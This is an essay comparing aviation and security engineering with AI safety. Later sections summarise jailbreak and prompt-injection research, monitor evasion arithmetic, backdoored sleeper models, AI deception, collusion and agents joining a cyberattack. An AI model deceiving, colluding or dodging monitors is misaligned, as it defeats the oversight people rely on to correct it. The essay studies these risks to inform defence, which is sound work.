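In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, Brown and Cox (2011) argue that probabilistic risk assessment can lead governments to protect the wrong things, because attackers use what they know to choose their actions. In one of their examples, experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood. The attacker learns of the ranking and avoids the top two, for which the defenders may have prepared, and the bottom two, which look too hard. He chooses the third, which makes the experts' ranking wrong.

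Another attacker might trust the experts and try whatever they rank as most likely to succeed. Their ranking would then come true, but so would a random ranking if the attacker followed it. The same ranking can be self-defeating or self-fulfilling, depending on how the attacker uses it.

Keeping the estimates secret doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose an attacker must choose between target A, where an attack has a 30 percent chance of succeeding, and target B, where it has a 60 percent chance. A successful attack on an undefended target would kill a million people. The defender can protect one target heavily, which cuts the toll there to 100,000, or protect both lightly, which cuts it to 200,000 at either.

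On this information, the attacker should choose B, so the defender should protect B heavily. But the attacker may be able to find out beforehand whether an attack on B would work. There is a 40 percent chance that it would not, and he would then switch to A. If he can investigate both targets, he attacks only where he knows he will succeed, and Brown and Cox assume he chooses A if both would work. Their figures give the following expected deaths:

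| Defense | Attacker learns nothing more | Attacker investigates B | Attacker investigates both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A heavily | 600,000 | 612,000 | 450,000 |
| B heavily | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 |
| Both lightly | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

Protecting B is best if the attacker learns nothing more. If the defender doesn't know what the attacker can find out, the minimax choice is to protect both targets lightly, because the result is then never worse than 144,000.

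Whether spreading defenses out is more robust depends on how well light protection works. If light protection cut the toll only to 500,000, the worst result from protecting both would be 360,000 expected deaths, and protecting B heavily would be better under either rule.

One of Brown and Cox's conclusions from the example seems wrong. They say the defender's risk is lowest when the attacker can investigate both targets, because he may then decide not to attack. He does attack less often, in 72 percent of cases instead of all of them, but every attack succeeds. An attacker with no further information would succeed 60 percent of the time. The better-informed attacker kills more people on average, whether the defender protects B, protects both or does nothing.

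Past attacks can mislead defenders too. Brown and Cox invented these records:

| Attackers | Successes against A | Successes against B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46 percent) | 110 of 1,011 (11 percent) |
| Skilled | 500 of 1,000 (50 percent) | 10 of 11 (91 percent) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5 percent) | 100 of 1,000 (10 percent) |

B is easier than A for both groups to attack. A defender who sees only the first row will think that A is about four times as vulnerable, but only because the skilled attackers mostly chose it. If the defender strengthens A and the attackers move to B, each group will succeed about twice as often as it did before.

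### The case for estimating anyway

Brown and Cox were criticizing a 2010 article by Barry Ezell and colleagues, who argued that probabilities for terrorism are not fundamentally different from those for natural disasters or machine failures, since both depend on what the analyst currently knows. On this view, expected harm is a useful first indication of where to spend money.

Ezell answered in a letter that intelligence analysts already consider terrorists' knowledge when estimating the chance of an attack. He also objected that Brown and Cox had used toy examples and had not shown that their own methods would work on real problems.

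In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, Brown and Cox (2011) reply that analysts cannot use knowledge they don't have, and that a small counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. They are right about both, but Ezell's second objection still has some force, because a two-target example shows that the usual method can fail, but not how often it fails in practice or whether the alternative does better with thousands of targets.

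Their evidence about experts is weaker. Citing the psychologist Philip Tetlock, they say that expert forecasts of political conflict tend to be slightly worse than random guesses. In later tournaments funded by a US intelligence research agency, Tetlock's own team found people who forecast world events much better than chance. But those events were mostly elections, wars and treaties, and the people involved had little reason to read the forecasts and act differently.

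Brown and Cox are more convincing about how to measure success. Ezell had pointed to the high standards of 80 percent accuracy and 70 percent precision for a Pentagon system that forecasts crises. Brown and Cox quote an evaluation which warned that a model could come close to those figures largely by predicting that the recent past would continue. Such a model would miss the start of every new conflict.

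They instead recommend listing the probabilities that an attacker might plausibly act on and choosing the defense that does best under the worst of them. They also want governments to calculate how to keep power grids and other networks running after an attack, whoever carries it out. This is close to designing for assumed damage. But the defender still has to decide which targets and which kinds of knowledge belong on the list. No government can prepare every building for the worst attack, so it usually ends up using some estimate of likelihood to divide the money.

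### An airplane that assumes a bomb

On December 21, 1988, a bomb in the cargo hold destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing all 259 people on board and 11 on the ground. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, adopted security standards for airplane design in 1997, and the United States added most of them to its own rules in 2008.

Boeing and the US airlines' association had asked for a formal risk analysis first, to compare the rule with other ways of spending money on security. FAA's *Security Related Considerations in the Design and Operation of Transport Category Airplanes* (2008) explains that the agency refused because the tool they suggested was still under development and it knew of no other suitable one. The agency relied instead on intelligence, some of it classified, that the threat was real, and on the principle of layered security.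 It did weigh costs and benefits when deciding which airplanes to cover, and it applied most of the rule only to new designs because changing existing ones would cost too much.

The rule requires designers to keep systems that back each other up a minimum distance apart. The distance is the diameter of a sphere based on the hole rule for floors:

D = 2 × √(Ho ÷ π)

Ho is the area of the hole that the floor must survive. D is about 2.7 feet for the single-aisle fuselage with a hole of 5.8 square feet, and 5.05 feet for the largest required hole, 20 square feet.

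According to the eCFR, this sphere applies everywhere within the fuselage, although designers may use half of it beyond the bulkheads at either end of the cabin and cargo compartment. They may forgo the separation only where it is impracticable, and must then protect the systems in some other way. Under the guidance on burst engines, designers can accept a 1-in-20 chance of disaster because nobody aims the debris. Averaging over all possible places makes less sense for a bomb, because the person carrying it may be able to choose the spot.

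Manufacturers must also design a "least risk bomb location", a place where an explosion would do the least damage to the structure and controls. If the crew finds a suspicious device during a flight, they can move it there. The FAA's *Least Risk Bomb Location* (2008) describes one way for manufacturers to show that they have met this requirement. The designer assumes that airport security has failed and doesn't need to know how.

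These measures have limits. A safer place to put a bomb and better-separated controls probably would not have saved the airplane bombed over Lockerbie, because nobody found the bomb before it exploded and the explosion broke up the airplane's structure. The regulations are also public, so an attacker could try to make a hole larger than the one designers assumed. Airport screening makes this harder by limiting what people can bring on board, so the assumed damage is reasonable only if screening works fairly well.

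### The door that kept the captain out

Before 2001, a determined passenger could force open many cockpit doors. After hijackers took over four airliners on September 11, Congress ordered stronger doors, and the FAA's *Security Considerations in the Design of the Flightdeck on Transport Category Airplanes* (2002) put the requirement into effect in January 2002. The door must resist intruders, gunfire and fragments. The current version of the rule requires it to withstand an impact of 300 joules, about the energy of an 80-kilogram person running into it at 6 miles per hour, and a steady pull of 250 pounds on the handle.

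On March 24, 2015, the captain of Germanwings Flight 9525 left the cockpit during a flight from Barcelona to Düsseldorf. The co-pilot, now alone, deliberately set the airplane to descend. BEA's *D-AIPX Final Report Presentation* (2016) shows that the buzzer requesting access sounded about four minutes after the captain left. A minute later, knocking began on the door and went on for three and a half minutes. The airplane hit a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board.

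The cockpit door worked as its designers intended. BEA's *Accident to the Airbus A320-211 registered D-AIPX and operated by Germanwings* concludes that the security requirements made it impossible to enter the cockpit before the crash. The designers had assumed that the threat would come from the cabin. A door strong enough to stop a hijacker can also keep out a captain, so making it stronger would not have helped.

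The problem was also foreseeable, because in November 2013 the captain of LAM Mozambique Flight 470 had locked out his co-pilot and crashed the airplane, killing all 33 people on board.

The BEA still did not recommend changing the doors. It argued that no system could stop threats from both sides of the door, according to Euronews' *Germanwings crash BEA calls for less medical secrecy for pilots* (2016). A hijacker can force a crew member to open the door if people outside can always get in, but a pilot can lock everyone out if people inside can always refuse. The BEA focused instead on pilots' health, including help for those who hide an illness for fear of losing their license.

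Many European airlines began to require two people in the cockpit at all times. The BEA did not recommend making this compulsory, and European regulators relaxed their own advice in 2016. A second person might stop a pilot from deliberately crashing the plane, but the rule also brings more people into the cockpit and makes the crew open the door more often.

It is hard to say whether the stronger doors have prevented more deaths than they have caused. Hijackings have become much rarer since 2001, but screening improved at the same time, and passengers are now more likely to fight back.

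In 2007, pilots' groups commenting on the FAA's proposed security rule pointed out another weakness, which was that a strong door gives no protection while it is open. They asked for a second barrier. The FAA replied in 2008 that it did not expect to require one, but in 2023 it did so for new airplanes. The barrier must delay an intruder for as long as a crew member needs to open and reclose the door, and for at least five seconds. Because it only has to delay an intruder, it can be much lighter than the door.

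### A missile over Baghdad

On November 22, 2003, a missile hit the left wing of a DHL Airbus A300 cargo plane at about 8,000 feet after takeoff from Baghdad. The wing caught fire and the airplane lost all three hydraulic systems, as United 232 had in 1989. The three crew members steered by changing the thrust of the two engines and landed back at Baghdad without injury.

No airliner rule required the A300 to survive a missile. The structure held because the wing was stronger than it needed to be for the gentle flying that followed. The engines kept running and gave the crew some control. None of this depended on whether a missile, a burst engine or something else caused the damage. The present rule on separated systems would not have covered this damage, since it requires separation only inside the fuselage.

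In a more recent case, on December 25, 2024, an Azerbaijan Airlines Embraer 190 lost its hydraulics after damage from outside the airplane near Grozny, Russia. The crew flew it across the Caspian Sea, but it crashed near Aktau, Kazakhstan, killing 38 of the 67 people on board. Russia's president said in October 2025 that two Russian missiles had exploded near the airplane. Two flights are far too few to show how likely an airliner is to survive a missile. Both crews got as far as they did because the damage left them some way to steer.

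### False positions

Interference with satellite navigation is much more common. The signals are weak by the time they reach an airplane, so a stronger transmitter on the ground can drown them out (jamming). Spoofing is sending false signals that make a receiver calculate the wrong position or time.

IATA counted 220 percent more losses of GPS signal in 2024 than in 2021. OPSGROUP, an association of pilots and dispatchers, estimated that spoofing affected about 300 flights a day in January 2024 and 1,500 a day by August. Countries around the Baltic reported to ICAO that interference had affected almost 123,000 flights in the first four months of 2025. These figures measure different things, so they can't be combined into one trend, and most of the affected flights landed normally.

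Military forces cause much of the GPS interference, often to protect themselves from drones and missiles. Airliners are usually not the target, but past failure rates for GPS receivers still do little to predict the interference, because it depends on where armies put their transmitters.

An airplane that loses its GPS signal can use inertial navigation, which tracks movement with the airplane's own sensors, or radio beacons on the ground. The FAA keeps a reduced network of older beacons so that airplanes over most of the United States can reach an airport without GPS. This backup works whether the cause is a jammer, a solar storm or a broken satellite.

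Spoofing is harder to deal with because the receiver appears to be working. A false position can reach several systems at once. Some crews got ground warnings while cruising far above any mountain, and on some airplanes the false position corrupted the inertial system meant as a backup. Designers can reduce this danger by comparing position sources before combining them, and by keeping at least one source that GPS cannot alter.

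### What security engineers assume

Security engineers have a longer tradition of designing for opponents. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures everything but the key. An army can replace a stolen key in minutes but may need years to replace a cipher. Designers who follow this principle assume the opponent knows the whole design, so they don't have to forecast how much of it the opponent will learn.

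In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out principles for protecting computer systems. They recommended simple designs, which people can check thoroughly and which leave fewer places to attack. They also recommended that a system refuse access unless a rule specifically allows it, because a list of forbidden actions would miss any that nobody had thought of.

Another principle, least privilege, limits the damage from a successful attack even if the designer doesn't know how the attacker got in. Each program gets only the access it needs for its job. An attacker who takes over a program that can only read a calendar learns about some meetings, but if the program can also send money, the attacker can steal.

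Least privilege resembles the building rule about removing a column, but a captured program is worse than a missing column because it may keep running and do what the attacker wants. Designers should therefore assume that an attacker controls the part.

Saltzer and Schroeder also advised designers to minimize the mechanisms that users share, because these can carry information or damage from one user to another. Aircraft engineers look for shared causes of failure for much the same reason. This search matters even more against an opponent, because an attacker who finds one weakness in identical machines can use it on all of them the same day.

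These principles don't remove forecasting entirely, because designers still have to decide what an opponent can do. In 1996 the cryptographer Paul Kocher showed that the time a computer takes to do a calculation can reveal a secret key. The mathematics of the ciphers was not at fault. Their designers had considered opponents who read messages but hadn't considered that an opponent might time the calculations.

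### Inputs outside the list

Machine learning has a version of the same problem. In 2013 researchers found that they could make an image classifier, a program that learns from examples to label pictures, mislabel a picture by changing it so slightly that people saw no difference. Random noise of the same size rarely has this effect, but an opponent can use the classifier's responses to find the changes that do.

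The standard defense, adversarial training, uses minimax. For each picture, the training program looks for the most harmful change within an allowed set, then adjusts the classifier to handle it. It tries to make this quantity small:

average over pictures of (largest error over all allowed changes)

The set of allowed changes corresponds to an airplane's design envelope. In a common version, no pixel may change by more than a small amount, perhaps 8 steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. Researchers chose this kind of set mainly because it is easy to calculate with.

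Many harmless changes fall outside the allowed set. If a picture shows a black post against a white wall and the camera moves by one pixel, some pixels at the edge of the post change from 0 to 255. People see the same post, but the change is more than 30 times the limit. Training on the allowed set therefore doesn't guarantee that a model can handle a small shift, a rotation or a little fog.

Daniel Kang and colleagues tested this in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019). They used kinds of change absent from the classifiers' training, including artificial fog and snow chosen to cause errors, and found that existing defenses gave little protection. In a related paper that year, they found that training against one kind of change sometimes made a classifier worse at handling another. An expanded version of the test in 2023, with 18 new kinds of change, was somewhat more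 encouraging, because some training methods protected against unfamiliar changes better than the standard one did.

The argument that many causes lead to few effects has a serious problem here, because nobody has found a short list of effects for altered pictures like the one that exists for damage to an airplane's skin. Two changes that look equally minor to a person can affect a classifier in quite different ways.

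The evidence on language models is similar. Developers train these models to refuse dangerous requests, and people look for jailbreaks, wordings that get around the refusal. In a related attack, prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page or email that a model will read. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, examined 12 published defenses against these attacks. In their original evaluations, most of the defenses had stopped almost all attacks. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defense, the attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the 12.

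The original tests mostly used a fixed collection of known attacks, which is a list of forecast failures. The later result is strong evidence that such tests overstate security. It is weaker evidence about commercial products, because a company can combine several defenses and close the accounts of people who keep trying, and because the researchers were experts with plenty of time and computing power.

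Some newer defenses make attacks harder. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that it had found jailbreaks that worked across many requests in every system it tested. But for two models released six months apart, the time its experts needed to find one for biological misuse rose from about 10 minutes to more than 7 hours. In January 2026 Anthropic, an AI developer, described a system of filters it had tested against attackers. In about 1,700 hours of attempts, no attacker got answers to all eight test questions that were as detailed as an unprotected model's. Anthropic was testing its own product, however, and the test covered only attacks that the participants thought of.

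Making a jailbreak take hours to find instead of minutes will stop many casual attackers. It helps less against a group that has the time, and once someone publishes a jailbreak, until the developer fixes it, other people can copy it without repeating the work.

Nobody can list all the harmful inputs, so some researchers try to limit the damage when one gets through. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues proposed such a system in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). One model sees only the user's request and writes a plan. A second model reads emails and web pages but cannot change the plan or take actions. An ordinary program checks where each piece of data may go. The system completed 77 percent of the tasks in a standard test, compared with 84 percent for an unprotected system.

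The protection doesn't depend on recognizing the malicious text, so new wording should not defeat it. But someone still has to write correct rules about where data may go. The rules also cover actions more than content, so if an email contains a lie, the second model can still repeat it in a summary.

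## Does the comparison with airplanes hold for AI systems?

The comparison holds fairly well for the equipment around an AI model, such as its tools, permissions and monitors, but much less well for the model itself. Suppose a company handles refunds with an AI agent, a program in which a language model takes actions on its own. Engineers can require the agent to cope with a database outage, and then test it by shutting the database down. But nobody knows how to specify how much damage the agent's judgment must withstand. Developers try to compensate with several layers of protection, but the layers may share weaknesses, and there is little evidence about how often they fail together.

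### What AI researchers have borrowed

Risk analysts usually start from the expected loss, which weights each possible harm by its likelihood. Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, argue that this is impractical for systems built on language models, because nobody can list every possible event or estimate how often each would occur, especially when opponents adapt. They instead recommend a catalog of more than 100 strategies from fields such as nuclear engineering, medicine and military science, most of which don't require these estimates.

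Some of the strategies carry over easily. A system that hands a case to a person when something looks abnormal is fail-safe, much like a train whose brakes engage when the air leaks out. Using several different filters on a model's inputs and outputs is a form of defense in depth.

The safety factor is harder to apply to AI systems. For a chatbot, Gutfraind and Bier suggest a margin in the choice of training data, by excluding material that might infringe a copyright or contain text planted by an attacker. This is sensible, but it can't be expressed as a ratio. An engineer can load a fitting to 1.5 times the expected force, but a developer can't test a chatbot the same way because there is no unit for measuring attempts to trick it.

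There is little evidence yet that the catalog makes AI systems safer. In an earlier study, Shi and Gutfraind reviewed its strategies for one existing system that answered questions from a knowledge base. They judged 15 percent of the strategies to be both new to the project and highly promising, and the project had already considered or adopted another 31 percent. So the catalog can give engineers ideas, but the figures don't show whether those ideas reduced errors.

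AI companies' safety policies rely more on forecasting failures. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes policies in which a company lists ways its systems could cause a catastrophe, tests for the abilities each would require, and adds safeguards when a system's abilities reach a set level. The company has no test for a danger missing from its list, and may have no safeguard against it. However, the rubric's seven criteria include robustness, which measures whether a policy accounts for uncertainties.

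AI companies also say they rely on defense in depth. According to *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025), OpenAI lists it as a core principle, and Google DeepMind cites it as a way to prevent misuse.

### Broken tools and reworded requests

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) drew on practice in aviation, nuclear power and other fields to define 12 measures of how dependably an agent behaves. They used these measures to test 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The agents worked on 165 general questions that required browsing the web and handling files, and on 26 customer-service tasks for a simulated airline.

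To test robustness, the researchers disturbed the agents in three ways. They made tools time out or return errors, with a probability of 20 percent. They changed how data arrived, for instance by reordering fields or writing dates differently. They also reworded requests without changing the meaning. The score for each disturbance was

robustness = accuracy with the disturbance ÷ accuracy without it

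up to a maximum of 1. Most models kept nearly all their accuracy when tools failed or formats changed. Rewording did more harm to some models, particularly on the web questions.

An agent can handle a broken tool better than a reworded instruction, roughly as the argument for robustness would lead us to expect. A tool can fail for many reasons, but the agent sees only a few effects, such as no answer, an error message or a garbled reply, and it can usually try again or use another tool. Rewording an instruction can change the agent's understanding in far more ways. Rabanser and colleagues point out that on an open-ended task, a slight misreading can start the agent on a different search, and its later steps then build on the mistake.

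The results cover only a small sample of what can go wrong. The researchers left out deliberate attacks and tested each set of tasks with only one kind of software around the model.

They also ran every task five times to see whether the agents behaved consistently. If an agent succeeds on a task a share p of the time, its score for that task is

consistency = (2p − 1)²

An agent that succeeds all five times scores 1 for consistency, and so does one that fails all five times, because people can plan around a known weakness. Four successes out of five score 0.36, and three score only 0.04. Even recent models often failed at tasks they had shown they could do, and smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones. Overall reliability improved only slightly over about two years, while accuracy rose steadily.

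Testing an airplane wing is informative partly because an identical wing will behave in nearly the same way, but an AI agent that passes a test once may fail the same test the next day.

The newer models broke fewer rules in the airline tasks, and most violations were minor. But another language model judged the runs, and there were only 130 of them (26 tasks, five times each). An agent with no serious failures in 130 independent runs could still fail seriously about 2 percent of the time. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall score because an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99 percent of the time and causes a disaster in the other 1 percent.

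They also explain why they do not use the traditional definition of reliability, which is the probability that a system works for a set time under set conditions. An agent may reach the right result in an unsafe way, so people can disagree about whether it failed. Nobody can list all the requests and web pages an agent will encounter, and its surroundings keep changing as companies update their software.

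### Can anyone specify the job?

In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks these gaps rule out any simple transfer of engineering practice to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of work people do. Byrnes spent several years as a physicist at an engineering firm where his colleagues built guidance systems for submarine-launched missiles and a sensor package for a spacecraft that flew through the sun's outer atmosphere.

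He was answering Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who had criticized safety researchers for rejecting best practices from other fields. Achiam wanted a specification hundreds of pages long, with particular behaviors and acceptable errors for each use of AI.

According to Byrnes, engineers who build very reliable systems need to know three things:

- what the system should do in every situation that matters
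- what conditions it will face
- how it works, in enough detail to predict the measurements from each test

The third is why his colleagues compared the measurements from a vibration test with their predictions, as well as checking whether the part passed. A mismatch could reveal something they had left out.

Byrnes argues that general AI would meet none of these conditions. He imagines an AI that founds and runs a company as Jeff Bezos did. In 1994 nobody could have written instructions for running a modern cloud computing business, because no such business existed. The AI he imagines would be valuable because it could do things nobody knew how to specify.

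Byrnes still thinks the engineering practices are necessary. The spacecraft's sensor had to work the first time it entered the sun's atmosphere, and AI systems would also have to behave well the first time they had the chance to spread around the world and entrench their own power. He does not know how to achieve this, but he suspects that a useful specification would describe an AI's motives more than its actions.

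One reply is that designers only need to specify what an AI must not do. Many aviation rules work roughly this way. The tail rule requires that the airplane can still land after hitting the bird, but it doesn't specify where the pilot should fly. A commenter on Byrnes's post similarly suggests, based on the work of the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, that designers should specify the unwanted outcomes and the system states that could lead to them.

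Byrnes argues that a capable AI that obeys the letter of a list of prohibitions will find loopholes, however long the list is. An AI that obeyed the spirit of the list would need only the rule "Don't do bad things", but nobody knows how to build an AI that reliably obeys that rule.

His answer is strong against rules that the AI has to interpret, but weaker against limits that other equipment enforces. A program with no access to a bank account can't empty the account, however it interprets the rules. But the AI that runs a company would need a bank account, so the limits that make a system safest can also remove much of its value. The refund agent is an easier case because its owner can describe the job in a paragraph and cap each payment.

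Another commenter proposes starting with narrow tasks and making a model succeed at them 99.99 percent of the time. Byrnes compares this to testing a car on a warm, dry, indoor track. The car might be 99.99 percent reliable there and still crash on a cold, wet road. He thinks language models are better at reliability than at robustness, and cites the continuing success of jailbreaks as evidence.

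He also doubts that gradual progress would solve the problem. If a bomb of a certain size might ignite the atmosphere, he argues, testing one a tenth as large will not show whether the full-size bomb is safe. The bomb analogy fits if the danger begins suddenly at some level of ability. If failures become steadily more common as systems improve, failures in weaker systems will be useful warnings, and developers have already learned a lot about jailbreaks this way. It is hard to know in advance whether a particular danger will appear suddenly or gradually.

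### Decades of practice and one clear outcome

Airlines also had much longer to learn. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works at OpenAI, points out in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) that the rate of deaths per passenger-kilometer took about 50 years to fall roughly a hundredfold. At that pace, the rate would fall by a factor of only about 2.5 in ten years. He expected AI to reach human-level technical ability within two to four years.

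His other objection is that aviation has one clear outcome to track, whether the airplane landed safely. General AI can go wrong in as many ways as human intelligence can, including misuse, misinformation and social upheaval. These failures can also be harder to detect than a plane crash, which is usually obvious, because it may take years to notice that an AI adviser has been giving slightly bad advice to millions of people.

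Downer attributes aviation's reliability to long service with designs that change slowly, which makes the problem of time look worse for AI, since developers replace their models every few months. In some respects, though, software companies can learn faster than airlines, because they can record far more of what their systems do and can change every copy at once, as Airbus nearly did when it went back to the older A320 software. But each change also makes the earlier record weaker evidence of how reliable the current system is.

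Barak still sees value in the engineering approach. He expects no single insight to make AI safe and recommends defense in depth, with a fixed and sufficiently large share of computing power reserved for safety. He would also put more effort into detecting misuse than into refusing requests, because someone who wants a dangerous answer needs to get past a refusal only once but has to avoid detection on every attempt.

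Suppose a monitor catches 10 percent of suspicious requests and a person needs to make 50. If each request has an independent chance of being caught, the person gets through them all undetected only about once in 200 tries:

0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005

But if the monitor has a blind spot for that person's way of writing, it may miss all 50 as easily as it missed the first. The advantage of detection, like that of a backup engine, therefore depends on failures being independent.

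Barak thinks understanding what happens inside a model is neither necessary nor sufficient for making it safe, because people already hold corporations and complicated software to rules without fully understanding either. Byrnes, by contrast, thinks only deep understanding can justify confidence in a situation nobody has tested.

Aircraft engineers can require an aircraft floor to survive a hole without knowing what will cause it, but they understand how the floor carries its load. AI engineers know much less about how a model arrives at a decision. The comparison therefore seems to support Byrnes when the model itself has to be safe, and Barak when a well-understood barrier separates the model from the harm.

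### Ten layers or one

The main attraction of defense in depth is arithmetic. Dung and Mai give the example of ten protections that each fail 10 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases:

0.1¹⁰ = 0.0000000001

If the failures are perfectly correlated, all ten layers fail together 10 percent of the time, so ten layers protect no better than one. Real protections are probably between independence and perfect correlation. In the beta-factor model, if a shared cause accounts for 5 percent of each layer's failures, all ten fail together about once in 200 cases.

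To see how much real techniques might overlap, Dung and Mai compared seven ways of training or building AI systems so that they do not cause harm:

- **Human feedback:** people rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated behavior more likely.
- **AI feedback:** another model does the rating, following principles that people wrote.
- **Weak-to-strong training:** a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model, in the hope that the model will do better than its supervisor.
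- **Debate:** two models argue opposite sides, and a person picks the winner.
- **Representation engineering:** researchers find patterns inside a model that correspond to ideas such as honesty, and strengthen or weaken them.
- **Scientist AI:** Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals.
- **Iterated amplification:** a person splits a hard task into parts for weaker AIs, and developers train a stronger AI on the combined result.

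They then asked whether each technique could fail under seven conditions. A "yes" in the table means that it could. "Emergent misalignment" means that training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in many other areas. "Early deception" means that a model learns early in its development to pretend that it shares its developers' aims.

| Condition | Human feedback | AI feedback | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering | Scientist AI | Iterated amplification |
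|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers won't pay the extra cost | No | No | No | Unclear | No | Yes | Yes |
| Extreme or sudden gains in ability | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear | No |
| Early deception | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| AIs collude | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear | No |
| Emergent misalignment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Checking work is about as hard as doing it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
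| Good behavior in training doesn't carry over | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training require the fewest resources to use, but all three could fail under the same five conditions. This might be expected, since they all adjust a model in much the same way after its initial training. Combining them therefore provides less independent backup than adding a second engine to an airplane.

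Scientist AI and iterated amplification have the fewest weaknesses in the table, but developers may not be willing to pay for them, so Dung and Mai suggest public funding. They also recommend research on combining debate with representation engineering, because they think only the last condition could make both fail. This combination is still a proposal, since nobody has yet shown that debate works in a leading language model.

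More broadly, they advise valuing protections that fail differently from the rest, even if they fail more often. Suppose the first layer fails 10 percent of the time. Adding an independent second layer that fails 20 percent of the time lowers the combined failure rate to 2 percent. Adding one that fails 5 percent of the time, but only when the first also fails, lowers it only to 5 percent.

The table is best read as a list of hypotheses, because Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory and base it on their reading of the literature, not on measurements of joint failure. Their text is also inconsistent with the table in several places. They write that iterated amplification may be vulnerable to deception and collusion, but mark it as vulnerable to neither in the table. They count extreme ability as a weakness of Scientist AI in the text, but mark it "unclear" in the table. In their discussion,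 they name deception as the only weakness of representation engineering, although both the table and their earlier analysis also include the last condition.

A yes-or-no table also can't show how likely a condition is or how badly a technique would fail under it. Two techniques that both fail under a rare condition may still work well together. Dung and Mai deliberately left out monitoring, safety tests and legal controls, which may fail for other reasons. The overlap between training techniques therefore doesn't show that all of a company's protections would fail together.

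They cite one experiment that supports their concern. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that made the model misbehave. Human feedback, further training on good examples and adversarial training did not reliably remove it, even in combination. The result shows that several standard techniques can fail on the same problem, but not how often such behavior arises by itself, because the researchers planted the backdoor on purpose.

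### Do different models make the same mistakes?

deVadoss and Artzt, who proposed having AI models vote on decisions, take their rule from the study of distributed computing. To tolerate f components that may behave in any way at all, including maliciously, a system needs at least

3f + 1 components

so four models can tolerate one bad one, and seven can tolerate two. The rule is useful only if the designer knows how many models could go wrong at once. If all four share a flaw, they will agree on the wrong answer and the vote will make it look more trustworthy.

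DeVadoss and Artzt know this and recommend models with different designs, training data and suppliers. They point to the Space Shuttle, whose four main flight computers could outvote a faulty one, with a fifth, independent computer as a backup.

Evidence on language models suggests that using different suppliers reduces shared errors less than one might hope. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues studied more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. On a question with four options, two models choosing wrong answers at random would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when they shared neither.

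Shashwat Goel and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). They found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. When they used one model to grade others, it favored those whose mistakes resembled its own. This is a problem for any layer of protection in which one AI checks another.

These studies mostly used test questions, and a wrong answer on a test is very different from a dangerous action. The 60 percent figure measures how often two models make the same mistake when both are mistaken, not how often both are mistaken. Rabanser and colleagues say that AI agents' failures are often correlated, but they did not measure the correlation. Putting 60 percent into the beta-factor formula therefore would not give the risk from real AI systems.

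Voting can also be the wrong way to use several models. In one of deVadoss and Artzt's examples, four of a self-driving car's five modules classify an object on the road as a plastic bag and one classifies it as a person. The car follows the majority and keeps going, even though hitting a person could kill them and braking for a bag would only delay the car by a few seconds. Slowing down whenever even one module detects a person would be safer, though the car would also brake for more bags. The Gothenburg signals followed a similar rule, turning red whenever their two programs disagreed.

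Suppose a developer runs 1,200 similar agents on the same task, and more than half of them join a cyberattack. So many agents are unlikely to go wrong independently. They may share a flaw, or, if they could communicate, some may have joined because others did. To tell these explanations apart, an investigator would need to know what similar agents do when they cannot communicate.

The agents that did not join would give no protection just by staying out. An airplane can fly on one working engine, but a single agent may be enough to carry out an attack. If each of the 1,200 agents independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting one, the chance that at least one does is

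1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 70 percent

Extra agents add safety only if they can stop one another, or if an action needs approval from several of them. Otherwise, adding agents mostly adds chances for something to go wrong.

### Arguing for safety in advance

Aircraft manufacturers have to convince a regulator that a design is safe before it carries passengers. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) proposes something similar for AI. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. Six British industries already use safety cases.

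The developer might argue that a system is too weak to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent one, or that the system can be trusted not to cause one even if it could. For much more powerful systems, the developer might rely on the judgment of other AIs that people have good reason to trust.

Rare failures make it hard to argue that an AI system can be trusted. A developer can test a model on many inputs, but users will try far more, and one of those might make it do something disastrous. Clymer and colleagues do not think developers can show that every copy of a model will always behave well. They suggest designing for fault tolerance instead, so that no single failure is catastrophic.

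They compare this to a car whose brake cable very occasionally snaps. The manufacturer may never see it happen in testing, but with enough cars on the road it will happen to somebody. If each wheel has an independent brake, the driver can still stop. For AI, they describe using other models, which they call watchdogs, to check an agent's actions. In one arrangement, three models would have to misbehave before anything terrible happened.

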